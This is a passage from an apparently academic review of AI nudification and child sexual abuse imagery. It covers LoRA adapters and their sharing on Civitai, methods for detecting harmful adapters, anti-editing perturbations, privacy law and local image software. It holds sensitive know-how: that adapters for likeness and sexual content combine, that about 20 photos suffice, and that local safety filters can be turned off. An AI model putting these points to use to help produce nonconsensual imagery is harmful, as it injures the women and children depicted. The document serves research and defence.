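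After training, a user can keep the adapter as a separate file or add $BA$ to $W$ once and save the merged model, which runs as fast as the original. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original. Hu's team cut the storage for each new version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter at about 25 MB, compared with about 5 GB for the full model.

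### Why adapters are hard to control

A 25 MB file is easy to copy, store and send. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluation without Generation* that adapters are a particular risk for child sexual abuse material because offenders can easily exchange them.

An adapter can also be shared without its base model. It can't generate images on its own and fits only a model whose matrices have the right shapes, but nearly everyone who wants an adapter already has the base model or can download it lawfully. The base model's developer isn't involved in making the adapter and may never learn that it exists. A safeguard that the developer trained into $W$ can fail once someone adds $BA$, which is how fine-tuning undid the filtering and erasure described earlier.

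Several adapters can work together. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, describe methods that mix adapters as plug-ins so that a language model can handle new combinations of tasks. The simplest form of mixing just adds the corrections:

$$W' = W + \sum_{j} s_j\,\frac{\alpha_j}{r_j}\,B_jA_j$$

where $s_j$ is the strength that the user gives to adapter $j$. An adapter for woodcuts and another for a particular lighthouse can give a woodcut of that lighthouse, although the corrections sometimes interfere with each other. In nudification, one file can supply a person's likeness and another the sexual content, so neither has to contain the combination. People can also merge adapters permanently into a full model. Wang and colleagues found 63 models whose makers reported doing so, and in such a model there is no longer a separate adapter for a moderator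 to examine.

The main difficulty for a hosting platform is telling harmful adapters from others, because they have the same format and often come from the same training software as adapters for landscapes or cartoon characters. Demand is mixed on Bounties, Civitai's paid-request feature. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 public requests made between October 2023 and January 2025. Adapters were the most requested item, with 2,984 requests (62%), followed by finished images with 1,475.

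About 47% of the adapter requests were for adult material, broadly defined to include any request with one example picture rated for partial nudity or graphic violence. Among requests of all types, 30% concerned fictional characters, and others asked for art styles, clothes or scenery. The team confirmed 323 requests for images or models of real people, of which only 24 were openly explicit. Requesters paid about five or six dollars on average. An adapter gives the buyer more for that price than a picture does, because the buyer can reuse it indefinitely and pass it on, which is why Ghosh and colleagues describe adapters as reusable tools.

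### How many there are

Most of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai were adapters, with 27,549 (80%) tagged "LoRA". By December 2024, the celebrity models had averaged about 430 downloads each. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025.

A few people made a large share of the models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. Half of the accounts had shared only one model. Removing the busiest uploaders would therefore have cut the total noticeably, but left well over a thousand people who had learned to make a model.

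Making a LoRA adapter of a person takes few photographs. Hawkins and colleagues found many listings whose makers said they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person, and guidance on Civitai suggested 20 to 30 for Flux. Some of the most popular models used around 200. The researchers took these figures from listings and tutorials and didn't train any models themselves, so they report how many pictures makers thought were enough but didn't test how good a likeness 20 pictures give. Many people have far more than 20 pictures on a single social media account.

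Flux seems to have attracted users who wanted likenesses of real people. In the separate set that Hawkins's team labelled by hand, 29% of Flux variants depicted real people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants. Among Flux adapters on Civitai, the share reached 44% in December 2024. The set excluded models with few downloads, so the share among all uploads may differ.

Wang's collection of 23,947 models for prohibited or restricted uses included 22,806 adapters (95%). Few models in the collection were labeled for real-person likenesses. Most were for sexual content with no named person, or for copyrighted characters.

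Many adapters are also made for harmless uses. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected data on 63,288 image adapters from one large platform. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite hundreds of thousands of adapters trained through Civitai in a single month. Any method of checking so many adapters must use few resources per adapter and almost never flag a harmless one.

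### How much an adapter adds

In Wang's test of harmfulness, specialised models scored higher than base models mainly on the subjects their makers had trained them for. They scored 3.42 out of 5 on those subjects, compared with 3.07 for base models, but averaged only 3.12 across all the test prompts.

Many makers tell users to include trigger words in the prompt, which activate what the adapter has learned. With these words, the score on the target subject rose slightly, to 3.49, but across all prompts the score for how well the picture matched the text fell from 2.91 to 2.66. The trigger words evidently pull pictures towards the adapter's subject even if the user has asked for something else.

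These gains are modest, but they understate how much adapters matter for nudification because the harmfulness score did not measure whether anyone was recognisable. Adapters' most important contribution to nudification is likeness, which for a private person comes entirely from an identity adapter.

### Telling what an adapter is for

A platform that wants to refuse harmful adapters can read what the uploader wrote, generate some pictures, or examine the adapter itself. Researchers have tested all of these:

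| Approach | What the examiner needs | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the listing (Wang and colleagues) | Title, tags, description and sample pictures | 500 listings | 90% accuracy |
| Generating pictures (Yuan and colleagues) | The adapter, its base model and a prompt that works | 50 celebrity adapters | 51% to 75% accuracy, depending on the method |
| Comparing errors on reference photographs (Yuan and colleagues) | The adapter, its base model and a few photographs of the person | The same 50 adapters | 92% accuracy |
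| Probing with random noise (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | The adapter, its base model and labelled examples | 126 CSAM adapters and about 1,000 others | Found all 126; false alarms up to about 4% |
| Reading the weights (Africa and colleagues) | The adapter and labelled harmless examples | 300 adapters trained on faces of different ages | Ranking score of 0.993 out of 1 |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because each method performs a different task. Wang's classifier identifies what a listing advertises, Yuan's tools search for one named person, and the last two methods sort adapters into broad categories.

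### Reading the listing

Wang's classifier found 94% of the harmful uses that human experts had identified, and 88% of its labels were correct. The experts worked from the same kind of listing as the software, so these figures show that a language model can read a listing about as well as a person can, but they don't measure whether the listing is true. If an uploader describes a sexual adapter as a portrait tool, the software and the expert will probably both accept the description.

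Adapter files can also include a record of how they were trained, but it often lacks detail. In the survey by Africa and colleagues, 21% of the adapters had a detailed record, including information about the training images and captions. Another 45% listed only the base model, the number of training steps and a single trigger word. Uploaders control these records and can leave things out. Suriyakumar's team compared roughly a thousand adapters from Civitai and found that those for adult content had typically been trained somewhat differently from the rest. The two groups overlapped heavily, though, so a training record is weak evidence of whether a particular adapter is for adult content.

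Platforms do not always apply their own labels consistently either. Civitai put a notice on requests involving real people saying that only non-sexual images were allowed. Ghosh and colleagues found it missing from 14% of the non-explicit requests for real people and from 42% of the explicit ones, where it mattered most. The second figure is based on only 24 requests, 10 of which lacked the notice.

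Reading listings is still worthwhile because it takes few resources, is lawful and catches people who advertise openly. Stricter rules will probably make it less effective by giving uploaders a reason to stop advertising.

### Generating test pictures

Running an adapter and looking at its output is an unreliable way to tell what it has learned, even with harmless subjects. Yuan's team trained adapters on 50 celebrities and tested six methods of detecting from generated pictures whether an adapter had learned a particular celebrity. One method found only 6% of the cases in which the adapter had. Another found 98% but also flagged nearly all the cases in which it had not. The best method was right 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and took about 19 minutes per check.

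The examiner may not know the right prompt. Wang and colleagues found that 77% of harmful models came with trigger words, many of which had little obvious connection to the subject, and the other 23% disclosed none. Recognising the result can also be difficult. Yuan and colleagues point out that software trained on ordinary photographs often does poorly on generated images, particularly when an automated search has produced a strange prompt.

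For CSAM, the test is illegal in many places. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that even attempting to generate such material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose. Legislation for England and Wales creates a defence for testing, but the defence is not yet in force.

For adults, the objection is mainly ethical. Mai and colleagues warn that sampling from a suspected model may create new intimate images of the victim, so the check would repeat the abuse it was meant to stop. A tester could ask only for a clothed portrait, which would be enough to establish a likeness. But Wang's team measured the drop in prompt-matching, and it suggests that an adapter trained on sexual pictures might produce a sexual image anyway.

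### Checking for one person without making a picture

Yuan's alternative uses the way diffusion models learn. The examiner takes a photograph of the person, mixes it with known noise, and has both the base model and the adapted model estimate the noise. The difference between their errors is

$$D = \lVert \epsilon_{\text{adapted}}(x_t)-\epsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t)-\epsilon \rVert^2$$

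where $x_t$ is the noisy photograph, $\epsilon$ is the noise that the examiner added, and the other two terms are the models' estimates of it. If the adapter has learned this person's face, the adapted model should do relatively well on her photographs, and $D$ will be lower than it is for unrelated pictures. The software calculates $D$ for 100 unrelated pictures and then checks whether the values for the person stand out.

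This is harder because the examiner doesn't know which words the maker used in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that the prompt matters most in the early steps of generation, when the picture is still mostly noise. Those steps also best reveal what an adapter has learned. So for the early steps, they restored the base model's layers that connect text to image and kept the adapter's other changes. The method was over 90% accurate on 690 models from a public platform, covering celebrities and characters from cartoons, games and films.

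This approach would suit a complaint from someone who has found a suspicious listing, because she could supply ordinary photographs and nobody would have to make or look at an intimate image. It would work much less well for searching a whole platform, because the published figures for celebrities imply a false alarm for roughly one in ten adapters that had not learned the person. At that rate, comparing one woman's photographs with 10,000 unrelated adapters would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

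Mai and colleagues consider matching an adapter to a particular victim an unsolved problem, and say that existing methods detect concepts or categories rather than identities. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since Yuan's team did test for individual celebrities. But celebrities are easier to study because many photographs of them are available, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for private people. It also detects only the likeness, so it could give the same result for an adapter that makes film posters of an actress and one that makes sexual images of her.

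The method cannot help with CSAM at all if it needs examples of the material as reference pictures, because holding them is itself unlawful.

### Sorting adapters by their internal traces

Suriyakumar's team, which included researchers from the child-safety organisation Thorn, needed a method with no prompts and no reference pictures. Their solution, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise into the adapted model and records the activity in its middle layers as it removes the noise. The software never converts the result into an image. It averages the recordings over many samples of noise:

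$$\Phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bar{H}(\nu_j)$$

where $\nu_j$ is one sample of noise, $\bar{H}(\nu_j)$ is the average internal activity it causes, and $m$ is the number of samples. The result, $\Phi$, is a list of numbers that describes how the adapter changes the model's behaviour. A simple classifier then learns to separate the lists for harmful adapters from those for harmless ones.

This is the only one of the methods with published results on real CSAM adapters. Authorised organisations held the files, and the researchers never possessed them. The classifier found every adapter in the test, which covered 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for Flux. These samples are small, and a classifier that misses as many as 15% of adapters in the long run could still find 18 out of 18 by chance.

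False alarms would cause more trouble in practice. The classifier labelled 4.2% of the ordinary, non-sexual Flux adapters as CSAM, compared with under 1% for the two older models. At that rate, a platform that received 10,000 harmless Flux adapters and ten harmful ones would flag all ten along with about 420 harmless ones, and its staff could not lawfully generate images to check them. The method can rank files for human review, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to accuse anyone. Some of the adult adapters it flagged may have been correct detections, since their makers could have included abuse images in the training data.

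The UK team's method is simpler still, because it never runs the model. It uses the structure of $BA$ directly. In the ideal case an adapter that has learned one subject has the form

$$\Delta W = \gamma\,w\,a^{\top}$$

where $a$ is the cue that activates it, $w$ is what it adds to the layer's output, and $\gamma$ is its strength. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the strongest output direction in any matrix, and here that direction is $w$. Changing the trigger word alters $a$, and turning the adapter up or down alters $\gamma$, but $w$ has to stay much the same if the adapter is still to draw its subject. The software collects this direction from each of a set of layers and passes the collection to a classifier. It needs no prompts and no graphics processor, so a platform could run it on every upload.

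The researchers measured the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen adapter from the right category above one from another category. Random guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.976 on average across 957 adapters for seven kinds of harmless subject, such as birds, textures and faces. When it had to choose a single category for each adapter, its accuracy averaged 76% per category, so a high ranking score can overstate how reliably this kind of tool classifies individual adapters.

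The team used apparent age as a stand-in for CSAM, and trained adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. The classifier told the three groups apart almost perfectly. It also gave no confident answer for any of 627 adapters unrelated to faces, which is what a platform would want. When the team hid the subject behind a trigger word, so that the adapter seemed innocuous in normal use, the ranking score for child subjects was still 0.96. The classifier therefore has an advantage over testing adapters by generating pictures, because a tester who does not know the trigger word may see nothing wrong.

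But none of these adapters contained sexual content. A detector for childlike faces would also react to an adapter a parent made for a family picture book, and the study does not show that the method can identify adapters that combine children with sexual content. Suriyakumar's attempts to classify real CSAM adapters from raw weights did much worse than noise probing, with ranking scores between 0.68 and 0.87. Those attempts used a cruder summary of the weights, so the UK method may do better, but nobody has published that comparison on real cases. On harmless subjects, combining both methods worked better than using either alone.

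Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective ways to evade their detector, and withheld the details. A platform that adopted this kind of screening would have to keep updating it, as it would a spam filter.

### From what a file can do to what it is for

All of these methods examine one adapter at a time. Suriyakumar and colleagues limit their claims to adapters trained directly on the harmful material, and exclude abilities that come from combining several files. This exclusion is serious for nudification. An adapter trained on a woman's holiday photographs contains her likeness but nothing sexual, and one trained on consenting adult performers contains no trace of her. Even if a perfect classifier identified the contents of each file correctly, someone could still use the two together to abuse her.

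Some of the new laws also depend on what the maker intended, which makes them harder for courts to apply. Mai and colleagues give England and Wales and Texas as examples, and know of no prosecution so far that shows how much evidence a court will require. One possible measure is uplift, or how much an adapter adds to what the base model could already do. It would work reasonably well for an adapter trained on sexual images of one person, but less well for one trained on ordinary photographs of the same person, because that adds only a likeness, which has innocent uses.

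Prosecutors could also try to show that particular images were in the training data. Mai and colleagues report that such tests work better on small, heavily trained adapters than on large models, but still do not consistently keep false positives as low as a criminal case requires. The investigator must also already have the picture. A prosecution might need to prove that a maker trained an adapter on images of a particular person together with sexual imagery, and how to prove this remains an open technical problem.

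Much of the evidence of intent will therefore come from where the maker shared the file, how they advertised it, and which prompts and filenames police find on the computer, rather than from the weights. A platform cannot rely on an uploader's description because the uploader may be lying, but a listing that openly offers sexual images of a named woman is good evidence against the uploader in court.

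An adapter file also contains no record of whether the person it depicts consented. Ghosh and colleagues found four paid requests in which the requester claimed that the person to be depicted was himself or his spouse. One requester did not say that the pictures showed his wife until other users had questioned the request. Civitai could not check the claim, and the woman could not confirm or deny it. A platform can avoid guessing at purpose by requiring proof of consent for every adapter of a real person, or by refusing all such adapters, as Civitai has done since 2025. Refusing them all also excludes people who want to share an adapter of their own face.

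## Photographs of the target and who is targeted

A base model and a sexual adapter work the same way whoever the victim is. Photographs tie the result to one real person, so a technique that needs only a few photographs puts more people at risk than one that needs many.

### From a large collection to one picture

Face swapping needed the most material. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) read 25 guides and tutorial threads on that site and found that makers of face-swap videos struggled mainly to get enough pictures of the target's face, learn the software and find a powerful enough computer. The price of a commissioned video depended partly on whether a collection of face pictures was available.

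An identity adapter needs fewer pictures, sometimes as few as 20. Together they show the face from several angles and with different expressions.

Altering or animating a photograph requires only that one image, because it already shows the person's face. An image-to-video model must invent any part of the person that the photograph doesn't show, so the likeness may become less accurate as the clip goes on.

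Private people used to have some protection because an abuser could rarely find enough pictures of them. A teacher with a single portrait on the school website was a poor target for a face swap, but one portrait is enough for an image-to-video model. This weakness predates diffusion models, since the 2019 undressing program also worked from one photograph.

Some users may also be making wholly generated scenes from a single photograph instead of an adapter. Cui and colleagues classed 53.47% of their 15,902 images, or about 8,500, as showing non-celebrities. Only 2,363 of the images were altered photographs, so at least 6,100 of the generated scenes showed non-celebrities. Yet nearly all the sexual identity adapters that users shared on the board depicted celebrities. Some users may have trained adapters on private people without sharing them, and others may have given the model one photograph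 as a reference. The detector could also have misclassified some altered photographs as generated scenes.

### Where the photographs come from

On the board that Cui's team studied, requesters usually supplied the photograph to be nudified, typically posting an ordinary, non-sexual picture of the target with a line of text. The team did not trace these pictures, which could have come from a public profile, a group chat or the requester's own phone.

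For larger collections, the best evidence comes from makers who describe their training data. Wang and colleagues found one model of a social media creator whose maker listed the creator's Instagram, X, Reddit and OnlyFans accounts as sources. For another 15 models of named creators, the makers said they had used the creators' social media content. These 16 are fewer than 2% of the 935 real-person models in the dataset, but the other makers may have used similar sources without saying so.

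OnlyFans is a subscription site where many performers sell sexual pictures of themselves. Performers who sell a picture have agreed to let subscribers see it, but this does not imply consent to the creation of a file that can generate any number of new pictures of them.

Hugging Face gives uploaders a field for naming their training datasets. Uploaders had filled it in for only 26 of the 621 models that Wang's team collected there, naming 22 datasets, three of which focused on deepfakes. The listings therefore give a platform little information about whose photographs were used to train a model.

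Of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, 1,165 were tagged "Instagram", 504 "YouTube", 317 "Twitch" and 287 "TikTok". These tags show where the person was known, and many of the pictures presumably came from there too. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Forum users seldom discuss the collections. Medeiros and colleagues found mentions of datasets in 1,869 of 282,154 posts (0.66%), compared with 13,834 posts that mentioned LoRA adapters. This may be because most users want a finished adapter and don't need the photographs used to train it. A person who trains an adapter on a colleague's holiday pictures also has no reason to announce it. The count therefore measures only discussion in one public thread, and the number of collections could be far larger.

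### Famous people and private people

In Cui's study, 55.78% of the nudified items showed people who were not celebrities. The share was higher for videos (60.26%) than for images, as one would expect if a video needs only one photograph. Non-celebrities made up an even larger share of the people targeted in requests, at 12,615 of 16,876 (74.75%). Providers answered requests for both groups at similar rates, 22% for non-celebrities and 25% for celebrities.

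The paper's abstract compares the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier studies and calls the difference a significant shift, but it gives no source for the 4.7%. The number may come from a misreading of Han and colleagues, who found that 95.3% of the people most often depicted on MrDeepFakes were women, which leaves 4.7% who were not.

Even an accurate figure from MrDeepFakes would be a poor baseline. The site allowed only celebrities, so the number of private people on it is weak evidence of how many people wanted to target them. Its rules required a social media personality to have more than 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on one of several other platforms.

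Users often ignored the rule. Han's team identified 3,803 people in the site's videos and looked up the 1,942 who appeared most often. Of these, 271 (14%) fell far below the thresholds, and 29 had no online presence the researchers could find. Two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters who had little or no social media following. The researchers think the true share of private people was probably higher, because they did not check the less frequent targets. They also acknowledge that some targets may have deleted their accounts after the abuse, which would make them look more obscure than they were.

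The 14% and the 55.78% are not directly comparable. Han's team counted people and applied MrDeepFakes' thresholds, while Cui's team counted pictures and videos and treated anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. A fitness instructor with 15,000 followers would be a celebrity by Cui's definition but a private person under the site's rules.

Cui's celebrity classifier also makes mistakes. One AI model tries to recognise the face, and a second checks the answer against the whole picture. Together they were right on 88% of 100 hand-labelled images. If every error had labelled a celebrity as a private person, the true share of private people would be about 44%. Most of the errors probably were of this kind, because the researchers told the models to name a celebrity only when very confident, and to treat good lighting and clean backgrounds as signs of fame. A minor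 influencer's selfie, for example, could easily be classified as a private person's. It is therefore uncertain whether private people were a majority, but classifier error cannot plausibly reduce their share to a few per cent.

The mix of targets also depends heavily on the forum. In the 4chan thread that Medeiros's team followed a few months earlier, the team labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and only 190 as requests for private people. Part of the contrast arises because the team looked only at text, so it could not tell who was targeted in a post with a photograph and the word "please". The two labels cover at most about a third of the posts asking for an image. But many users of the thread were also interested in making adapters, and it is easier to find enough pictures for one if the target is a celebrity.

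A few individuals may have influenced the mix of targets on Cui's board. The researchers identified 61 active providers, who posted about a fifth of all the nudified items. Some set rules for requests, and at least one refused requests for celebrities. Others asked for the target's name and her relationship to the requester, which ties the image to her real identity and makes it more dangerous to her.

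The studies establish that many targets are private people, and they give a good technical reason why targeting them has become easier. They do not establish how much the proportion of private targets has changed, because none measured the same place in the same way at different times.

Abuse of private people is also harder to see. Cui's team counted 2,700 celebrities among the targets, and the 50 most frequent accounted for 38% of the celebrity material. Images of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads, but images of a private person rarely left the thread where someone had requested them, so researchers who study popular sites will mostly miss them.

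### Women as targets

Studies that count different things agree closely on gender:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share showing women |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | The 1,942 people most often depicted on MrDeepFakes | 95.3% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 2,083 Stable Diffusion and Flux models of real people | 96.4% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 321 paid requests for images or models of real people | 90.0% |
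| Cui and colleagues | 864 sexual identity adapters that users shared on 4chan | 98.6% |

The share of women is lowest for the paid requests, most of which were not openly sexual, but 23 of the 24 explicit requests in that study were for women. Models of women received 98.4% of the Civitai downloads in Hawkins's sample.

These figures mostly describe famous people. Hawkins's team judged gender from names, and Cui's team used software to extract celebrities' names from adapter titles. Cui's paper gives no gender breakdown for the private people on 4chan, although some providers asked specifically for women in their rules.

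### Children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and works to have it removed, publishes the most regular figures on AI-made CSAM. According to the IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, still a relatively small proportion of all the reports they handled. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that this was 14% more than in 2024.

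The number of videos grew much faster. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports 3,440 AI videos in 2025, which often included real and recognisable children. It puts the increase at 26,362%, which implies about 13 videos the year before.

The growth continued in 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of the year, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts had recorded age and gender.

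These totals cover what one organisation's analysts found, so they depend partly on where and how hard the analysts looked. AI-made CSAM can also show a child who does not exist, so the totals do not measure how many children were nudified.

Surveys come closer to measuring how many children are targets, though their questions differ. In a Thorn survey published in March 2025, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said that someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. Indicator estimates that this would be about a million teenagers. Hawkins and colleagues cite a British survey in which 13% of teenagers had some experience of a sexually explicit deepfake, and an American one in which 15% of high-school students had heard of a deepfake of someone connected with their school. The last figure is a poor measure of the number of victims, because a whole school may hear about one incident.

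In August 2026, the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* described hundreds of British under-18s who had reported nude or sexual pictures of themselves as faked or manipulated. Children cannot always tell how such a picture was made, so some of the pictures may have been edited without AI.

### Invisible changes to photographs

People who want to keep posting pictures can run them through software that makes small changes to the pixels. The changes are meant to be invisible to people but to disrupt an image model. Some methods try to spoil the training of an adapter, and others try to spoil the editing or animation of a single picture. For editing, the software looks for a change that solves

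$$\max_{\eta}\; D\big(M(x),\,M(x+\eta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\eta$ is the change, $M$ is the model that an abuser might use, and $D$ measures how different two outputs are. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. A higher limit usually gives stronger protection, but the photograph begins to look grainy or blotchy. Methods against adapters work on a similar principle, except that they aim to make a model trained on the changed photographs learn the wrong thing.

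The protective changes have to survive the shrinking, compression and screenshots that photographs normally go through online. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) used 100 portraits to test four methods of protection against editing and four against software that makes a portrait appear to talk. They compared the software's output from each protected portrait with its output from the unprotected original, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical, so good protection should give a low score.

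After ordinary compression and resizing, the score rose for all eight methods. One method, designed to withstand compression by social networks, lost most of its protection, with its score rising from 0.51 to 0.88. Another kept most of its effect, rising only from 0.52 to 0.60. A third had scored 0.87 before any processing, which suggests that it had barely disrupted the edit. The four methods meant to protect against talking portraits started between 0.47 and 0.54 and ended between 0.65 and 0.71.

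Sun and colleagues give a plausible reason for this weakness. Compression and resizing keep what people notice in a picture and discard the fine detail, where the protective changes are hidden. Better engineering may not fully remove the weakness, because the changes must be invisible.

Developers of these protections sometimes report better results. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that its own method against adapter-style training held up under several common kinds of image processing. However, it tested each kind separately, and Sun's team found that protection often fails when several are applied in sequence, as happens when people share a picture repeatedly. The two studies also tested different methods against different uses, so they may disagree less than they appear to. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion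 Personalization* (2025) compared existing methods on faces and paintings under the same conditions, and found that performance varied with the strength of the protective change and the task.

*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that altering photographs to protect them from AI editing did not fully disrupt the editing and sometimes made the edited picture follow the user's instructions more closely. The paper advises against using such protection without first rigorously checking its robustness.

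None of these experiments tested nudification. Sun's edits included adding sunglasses to a face. The results may overstate how well the protection works when software alters an existing photograph, because the software can leave the real face untouched. The protection would then have to spoil the generated body, and even a badly drawn body attached to a recognisable face can humiliate someone.

Protection against adapters assumes that every photograph of a person is protected before publication, which few people can manage. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026) compared methods under this condition, using 20 people with four photographs each. Most adults already have years of unprotected pictures online, some posted by friends, employers and schools. The paper's main comparison also trained adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model, while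 many abusers now use Flux. A person cannot update the protection on a photograph that others have already copied, so it would have to work against models that do not exist yet.

Such software might help someone who starts a new account and posts only protected pictures, at least against an abuser who needs a collection of photographs. It helps much less if the abuser needs only one old, unprotected portrait, and the person using the software may post more freely because she believes it works.

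### Private accounts and limits on scraping

Making an account private keeps strangers from browsing it. The IWF's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a guide for parents produced with Britain's National Crime Agency, includes practical privacy steps. They take little effort and are worth taking, but it is unclear how much private accounts reduce nudification. The people most likely to want an image of someone who is not a public figure are classmates, colleagues and former partners, who are often among the approved followers. Friends may also post group photographs on accounts that the target does not control.

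Staying private also has disadvantages, because a musician, an estate agent or a candidate for the local council needs to be visible to do the job. Advising people to post fewer pictures means asking them, and women in particular, to give up part of public life because of what other people might do.

Scraping means using software to copy large amounts of material from a website. A platform can slow it down by requiring a login, limiting how many pages an account can open, or blocking suspicious traffic. These measures can stop a company from copying millions of profiles to train a base model or build a face-search engine. They hardly affect someone who saves one or even 20 pictures of a woman by hand, because this looks the same to the platform as a friend browsing her photos.

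### Rights over an ordinary photograph

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a photograph of an identifiable person as personal data, so anyone who processes it needs a legal basis, and the person shown can often demand its deletion. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised in December 2024 that a generative model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice contains personal data. The same reasoning seems to apply to an identity adapter.

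However, the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity. In 2003, the EU's highest court ruled that the same exception in an earlier law did not apply to publishing information about people on an open website. Someone who uploads a target dataset or an adapter to a public site would therefore probably have to comply with the GDPR. It is less clear whether someone who trains an adapter at home and keeps it would have to comply. The target must also know that the file exists and who has it before she can ask for its deletion, and she will usually know neither if it is on an anonymous forum.

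The photographer normally owns the copyright in a portrait, so a woman may be able to demand the removal of her selfies but not of a picture that a friend took of her. Rights over a person's likeness fit the problem better. In the United States, though, they developed mainly to stop businesses from using someone's name or face for profit without permission, and a boy who nudifies a classmate is not using her image commercially. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give everyone rights against the sharing of realistic digital imitations of themselves. That would help a victim after someone had shared the image, but it would not restrict who could collect the photographs.

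Ordinary photographs are hard to regulate because nothing in them is unlawful. A state can ban possession of CSAM because the material is abusive whoever holds it, but the same 30 pictures of a woman might be held by her husband, her employer's press office, a fan or an abuser. Lawmakers would therefore have to regulate what someone does with the photographs, and there may be no evidence of that until an adapter or a nudified image exists.

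## Local interfaces, guides and how users learn

A downloaded image model is a large file of numbers that needs a program to load it and run the denoising steps. Programmers can write this program themselves, but most other people use a local interface, which is graphical software that runs on their own computer. It loads a base model and any adapters, takes a text prompt or a picture, runs the model and shows the result. The user works with menus, buttons and sliders instead of code.

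Some interfaces show the process as a diagram in which each box is an operation and the lines carry results from one box to the next. Users can save the diagram and its settings as a workflow file and share it. Someone may spend weeks finding settings that keep a face steady through a video clip, but a beginner who opens the saved workflow has the same settings within minutes.

A workflow for animating portraits is the same file whether the portrait shows a paid actor or a classmate, so a moderator who examines the file learns little about how people use it.

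### Ordinary software with many lawful uses

Wang and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that use any of the forbidden-use models in their collection. They found 1,102 and could classify 862. The largest group, with 267 projects, was visual workflow systems of the kind just described. The team judged only 15 projects to be designed for harmful services, so these models mostly appear in software that people also use for other things. The 240 unclassified projects had too little description to judge, and some may also be designed for harmful services.

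Sexual images are also often lawful. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports interviews with 28 adults who make sexual content with AI. Sixteen had assembled their own image-generation set-ups on computers they owned or rented. Some made art for video games or reference pictures for drawing, others explored their gender or an unusual fantasy, and two sex workers tried to produce pictures of themselves. Several valued local software for its privacy, which matters most to people with stigmatised interests or in countries with strict laws on sexual content. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) credits customisable open models with unprecedented creative opportunities, but also documents how customisation supports deepfakes and misogynistic imagery.

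Three of the 28 participants disclosed that they had also made NCII, although Mink's team had recruited only from communities whose rules forbade sharing it. Only one of the three worked mainly on a local set-up. The sample is far too small to show how common such abuse is among people who make AI sexual content, and other participants may not have disclosed it. Still, these cases show that a community's rules don't reliably indicate what its members do in private.

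### Why a local safety filter is optional

Some image models come with a safety filter, a separate program that checks each finished picture and withholds it if it looks sexual. A hosted service runs the filter on the company's computers, where users cannot access it. On a home computer, the owner controls the filter, and the model can generate pictures without it.

Wang's team collected 1,141 complete checkpoints for forbidden uses. Only 45 of them (about 4%) included the standard filter that Hugging Face distributes with its software for diffusion models, and the makers of eight of those 45 told users how to turn it off.

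The figure is weaker evidence of bad intent than it seems. The team did not report how many harmless checkpoints include the filter, and some makers may leave it out because they share only the weights. People who make models for lawful nude images also have a reason to omit it. Even when the filter is on, it can only detect whether a picture looks sexual and cannot detect whether the person in it consented.

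Wang and colleagues conclude that model-hosting platforms, and companies that run models for paying customers, should apply filters on their own servers so that protection does not depend on the people who make the models. These filters would cover images generated on those servers, but not images people generate at home.

### What forum users look for

The best counts of what people need for local use are in *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 4chan and Reddit study described earlier. Of the 282,154 posts in the 4chan thread, 34,276 (12%) mentioned at least one resource for making or sharing nudified images.

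| Resource | Posts that mention it | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 13,834 | 4.90% |
| Models | 10,009 | 3.55% |
| Prompts | 6,209 | 2.20% |
| Interfaces | 4,088 | 1.45% |
| File-sharing services | 4,014 | 1.42% |
| Hardware requirements | 2,304 | 0.82% |
| Guides on one text-hosting site | 811 | 0.29% |
| Commercial nudification products | 284 | 0.10% |

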